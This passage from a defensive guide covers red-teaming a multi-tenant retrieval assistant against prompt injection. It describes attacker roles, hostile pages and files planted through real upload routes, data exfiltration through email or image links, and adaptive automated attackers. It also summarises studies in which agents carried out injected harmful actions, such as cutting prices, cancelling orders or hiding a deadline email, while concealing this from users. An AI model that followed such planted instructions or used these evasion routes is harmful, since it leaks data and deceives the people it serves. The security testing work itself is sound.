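| At every change | All routes and roles for a few tenant pairs; blank labels; forged identifiers |
| Every night | All tenant pairs; logs; revocation and deletion; comparison of labels with upload records |
| Before each release | Comparison with and without Alder's documents; timing; filter switched off; deliberate faults |

The nightly tests matter even when nobody has changed the code, because new uploads, permissions and log settings can also cause leaks. A few of the tests should run in production, using the restricted canaries and the two extra tenants, since a test copy of the system may have different settings.

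If a production canary leaks, the operator should immediately close the route it took and search the records for real documents that leaked the same way. A leak test that fails before release should block the release, even if the failure affects only one pair of tenants.

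## Red-teaming the whole assistant

A leak test checks one rule, such as that a Birch user can't retrieve Alder's canary, and the tester knows the correct result in advance. A red team starts from a harmful goal and tries to reach it through any combination of weaknesses. Every leak test can pass while the pump page still gets Alder's supplier contract emailed to a stranger, because the Alder employee is allowed to read the contract and send email. A red team would count that as a success for the attacker, whether or not any rule had failed.

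The red team can be people, a program or both. The team begins with what a real attacker could write. Many published tests paste hostile text straight into the prompt, which skips the parser, the indexer and the ranking.

### Giving each attacker limits and goals

The team plays the Birch user, the outsider and the page owner separately, because they can write in different places and see different things.

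| Attacker | Can write | Can see | Attempts on the running system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch user | Questions, Birch's uploads and tickets | The replies to Birch | Hundreds |
| Outsider | One file that an Alder employee uploads | Only what reaches the outsider's own server or inbox | One |
| Page owner | Pages on one permitted site | The site's own logs | One version per visit by the scraper |

Each attacker then pursues four goals, and a program should be able to check whether the attacker has reached them.

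| Goal | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Details from Alder's canary contract reach the attacker |
| Unauthorized action | A ticket closes or an email goes out that no user asked for |
| False answer | The assistant tells an Alder employee that the pump seal fails at 80°C |
| Denial of service | The assistant no longer answers questions that it answered before the attack |

This makes twelve combinations. A team with little time can start with disclosure by the outsider and the page owner, since both can reach Alder's sessions without an account.

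The team plants its content through the system's real upload and scraping routes. A test account at Alder uploads the outsider's quotation through the ordinary form. The team puts the hostile page on a website it owns, and the scraper fetches it like any other page. The tests run in a copy of the system, because in production the page would come up for the staff of all 50 tenants. The copy contains synthetic documents and can send email only to the team's own addresses.

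Using the real routes also keeps the test fair. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI limited its attacking model, also called GPT-Red, to changing only one tool result or a few unprivileged files. Automatic checks rejected any attack that broke these limits. Without such checks, an automated attacker can score well by editing parts of the system that no real attacker could reach. An upload form imposes most of these limits by itself.

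The outsider gets only one live attempt but can rehearse. Anyone can buy access to a commercial model, guess at the assistant's instructions and practise on the imitation. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), describes its model doing something similar with an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red first tried its attacks on a close simulation, then used them on the live agent. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. The red team should therefore give its outsider a rehearsal copy, though a real outsider would rarely have a simulation as accurate as GPT-Red's.

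### Recording how far each attempt got

An attempt that fails because the page ranked sixth calls for a different response from one that fails because the email tool refused the address. The team therefore records the last stage that each attempt reached:

1. **Stored.** The hostile text survived parsing and cleaning and is in an indexed chunk.
2. **Retrieved.** The chunk was among the five in the prompt.
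3. **Obeyed.** The model requested the action the attacker wanted.
4. **Acted on.** The tool carried out the request.
5. **Data out.** The canary's details arrived at the attacker's address.

A false answer needs only the first two stages and a model that repeats the claim.

*Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar record for seven published attacks that try to make a shopping assistant recommend a certain product. Earlier tests gave the altered product descriptions directly to the model. When the researchers put them in the store and ran the whole search, about a fifth of those that had previously ranked tenth dropped out of the top ten.

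The effect of retrieval depended on the attack. An attack that added a fixed command to the product description succeeded in 41% of cases when the description went straight to the model, but in only 12% after a keyword search and reranking. The rate fell partly because the extra text made the description a worse match for the shopper's question. Another attack repeated the question in its text, and its success rate rose from 54.5% to 59.0% with vector search. The answering model was small and the store held only products, so these percentages are weak evidence about the example assistant.

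The same results show why an operator can't test each stage separately and multiply the rates: changing the text to pass one stage also changes its chances at the others. The command attack survived keyword retrieval 50.5% of the time. Multiplying this by 41% predicts a success rate of 20.7%, well above the measured 12%. For the attack that repeated the question, the prediction is 98.5% × 54.5%, or 53.7%, below the measured 59%.

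### A worked chain with invented rates

Suppose the page owner wants the assistant to email Alder's canary contract to an outside address. The team makes 10,000 attempts with a fixed set of hostile pages. All the rates in this example are invented.

| Stage | Share that passed, of those that reached it | Attempts left |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 80% | 8,000 |
| Retrieved | 50% | 4,000 |
| Obeyed | 5% | 200 |
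| Acted on | 80% | 160 |
| Data out | 75% | 120 |

The end result is 1.2%. Multiplying the rates is correct here because they all come from the same attempts, but it is no longer correct if the operator changes one rate and assumes the others will stay the same.

The operator considers three controls. Stricter cleaning would cut the stored rate from 80% to 40%, a newer model would cut the obeyed rate from 5% to 1%, and requiring an employee's approval for outside email would cut the acted-on rate from 80% to 2%. The team then lets the attacker adapt by moving the instructions from hidden text into plain view, writing the page around a likely question, and trying many wordings. The stored rate rises to 95% with or without stricter cleaning, and the retrieved rate becomes 80%. The obeyed rate rises to 40% with the old model and 20% with the newer one.

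| Control | Successes with the fixed pages | Successes with the adapted pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 1,824 |
| Stricter cleaning | 60 | 1,824 |
| Newer model | 24 | 912 |
| Approval for outside email | 3 | 46 |
| All three | 0.3 | 23 |

Approval reduces successful attacks the most in both columns, by a factor of 40. The newer model looks five times as safe in the test with fixed pages but only twice as safe against adapted pages. With all three controls, the estimate from the fixed pages is 0.3 successes in 10,000 attempts, while the adaptive attacker succeeds 23 times in 10,000.

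Even 23 may be too low, because the example keeps the approval rate at 2% and an attacker could raise it by making the email look more routine. The attacker could also put the data in an image address instead of an email, which the approval rule doesn't cover. The red team therefore has to be free to change its route as well as its wording.

### A public attack competition

In late 2025, Gray Swan worked with several AI developers and British and American government institutes to run a three-week public competition in indirect prompt injection, with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini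 2.5 Pro.

Each scenario began partway through a task, and the participant filled a marked slot in an email, file or web page. In most scenarios, the attack had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action without showing any sign of the attack in its final reply to the user. In one scenario, a user asked for urgent emails, and a successful attack made the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply. Seven scenarios used only the action check, and two used only the reply score.

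The requirement to stay hidden makes the attacks more dangerous, because a user who sees nothing wrong won't intervene. It also lowers the reported rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those attempts also passed the check on the reply. An operator should count harmful actions and concealment separately, because an email containing Alder's contract does harm even if the assistant mentions it afterwards.

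The averages also don't show how widespread the weaknesses were. In the main rounds, participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so there was little sign that participants were running out of ideas.

The set-up favoured the attackers in some ways. They saw the whole conversation, knew exactly which action to cause, and faced models without the vendors' additional filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the results an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the participants couldn't adjust an attack over several turns, and most of the models ran with their reasoning mode off. The attack text was already in the agent's working context, so the competition measured whether models carry out hostile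 instructions, not whether a hostile page would be stored or retrieved. All the models tested now have successors.

The model a red team practises on affects what it finds. The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks, this time against other models. Those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A team that develops its attacks on a cheap model may therefore see them all fail against a strong one and be falsely reassured. Practising on a strong model costs more but gives a more useful result.

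### What a fixed set of attacks misses

A fixed set of attacks takes little effort to run and tests the assistant the same way every time, but it goes out of date. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, on the messaging part of AgentDojo. All four resisted all 105 attacks, even with no policy on what their tools could do.

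Tool policies may still be needed in case an attack gets through. To test this, Zhou and colleagues changed their agent so that when it read planted instructions, it received them as its task. Up to 42% of the injections then succeeded without policies, and none succeeded with them. The policies also blocked legitimate work. Under attack, the agents completed 40% to 48% of their tasks with policies and 67% to 76% without.

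The builder of the example assistant can use the same method. In a test copy, a small program replaces the model. When the program finds a certain marker in a retrieved chunk, it requests whatever tool call the attacker wants. Any harmful call that goes through reveals a fault in the controls around the model. The test is very easy to repeat, and its result doesn't depend on which model the operator uses, but it doesn't measure how often a real model would follow the attacker's instructions.

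Measuring that requires attacks that change in response to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested two prompt-based defences, one that uses delimiters and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks that a program revised after each failure succeeded more than 95% of the time.

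The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is sometimes smaller. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest attack success rate, averaged over several defences on a small model, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. But some of the defences that looked strongest in the fixed test let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks, so a buyer who relied on that test could have chosen one of the weaker defences.

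### Automated attackers

A program can try far more wordings of an attack than a person can. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a sequence that limits the effort needed. The tester first runs existing attacks, then tries reworded versions of those that failed, and finally uses a language model to revise the remaining failures over ten rounds against the defence in place. One defence in the study failed noticeably only in the last step.

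GPT-Red is a stronger version of the same idea. OpenAI trained it by self-play, alongside several defending models that earned rewards for resisting its attacks and finishing their tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new methods. In a copy of the Gray Swan competition, it found a working attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants.

Wallace and colleagues caution that this doesn't make GPT-Red better than people at everything, because people may think of situations and kinds of attack that it never considers. The scenarios were also fixed in advance, so the comparison measured how well each found wording for an attack, not new routes. A person is more likely than a program to notice that the example assistant's notes go back into its own knowledge base, and the program can then search for text that exploits this.

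OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, but an operator can build a simpler attacker from a general-purpose model. In the same copy of the competition, GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could query the target and revise the attack.

Google DeepMind went further in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) by having several agents work together. Eight teams of two agents shared notes and saw one another's best results. Each agent could test 20 attacks, for 320 in all. The target was always a harmless but irrelevant tool call, so the test measured whether a model follows outside instructions rather than whether it recognises harm. The table shows the share of 100 scenarios in which no attack succeeded.

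| Model under attack | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |

The weaker attacker never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon, but the stronger one succeeded in a third of the scenarios. These figures don't predict how often real attackers would steal data, because the researchers had switched off the defences outside the model, and a model may follow a harmless instruction more readily than a harmful one. The gap between the two attackers shows that a red-team result depends as much on the attacker as on the model being tested.

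Controls outside the model can hold up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models under nine defences. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The testers had planted the secrets, which probably made them easier to filter than a price from Alder's contract, which the model can rephrase.

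### Reporting the result

A statement such as "the attack success rate was 2%" leaves out most of what a reader needs. For each attacker and goal, the report should give:

- the number of attempts allowed, and whether the rate counts attempts or scenarios
- the model or people who made the attacks, and what they could see
- which safeguards were on
- the stage each attempt reached
- the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant still completed

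Suppose the page owner gets 300 attempts in each of 20 disclosure scenarios and succeeds twice in each of three scenarios and never in the others. The success rate is 0.1% by attempt (6 of 6,000) and 15% by scenario (3 of 20). The per-attempt rate is closer to the risk from one careless attack, while the per-scenario rate is closer to what a patient attacker could achieve.

The team should run the main test with all safeguards on, because a real attacker faces them all. The team can then switch them off one at a time. If turning off the injection classifier raises the number of scenarios with disclosure from 3 to 18, the assistant depends heavily on a component that an attacker may learn to evade.

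Results on ordinary tasks belong in the report because an assistant that refuses every request would have a perfect security score. OpenAI checked GPT-5.6 for lost abilities and found that training against GPT-Red had not harmed its normal ones. An operator can ask the same 200 everyday questions, including some that need email or a saved note, with the safeguards on and off, and report both scores.

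### Turning findings into permanent tests

Suppose the team discovers that notes based on the pump page lose their "untrusted" label, and that the assistant later acts on one of them. The developer corrects the note tool. The operator then adds three tests:

- A direct test saves a note from a prompt that contains untrusted text and checks the note's label.
- A full test sends the hostile page through the scraper, uses the program that always obeys, and checks that the email tool refuses the later request.
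- A harmless test does the same with an ordinary page and checks that the note is saved and a colleague can still receive it.

The first two tests must fail on the old code, or they would not have caught the fault. The harmless test detects a fix that blocks all notes.

Findings that depend on the model's behaviour need repeated runs. Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks often failed when repeated on the same model. If an attack works 30% of the time, a single rerun will miss it 70% of the time, while ten independent reruns will all miss it only about 3% of the time. The operator should record how often the attack worked before the repair and use that rate to choose the number of reruns.

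The team should also write several variations of each attack and withhold some from the developers. Otherwise a developer may add a rule that catches only the exact wording in the report. OpenAI took a similar precaution with GPT-5.6. It trained the model on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for evaluation.

These saved attacks gradually become another fixed set, which the operator can use to check that old faults haven't returned but not to measure how the assistant would fare against new attacks. The operator should therefore bring back an adaptive attacker whenever it changes the model, adds a tool or accepts a new source of documents. It should also do so at regular intervals in between, because attackers get better models too.
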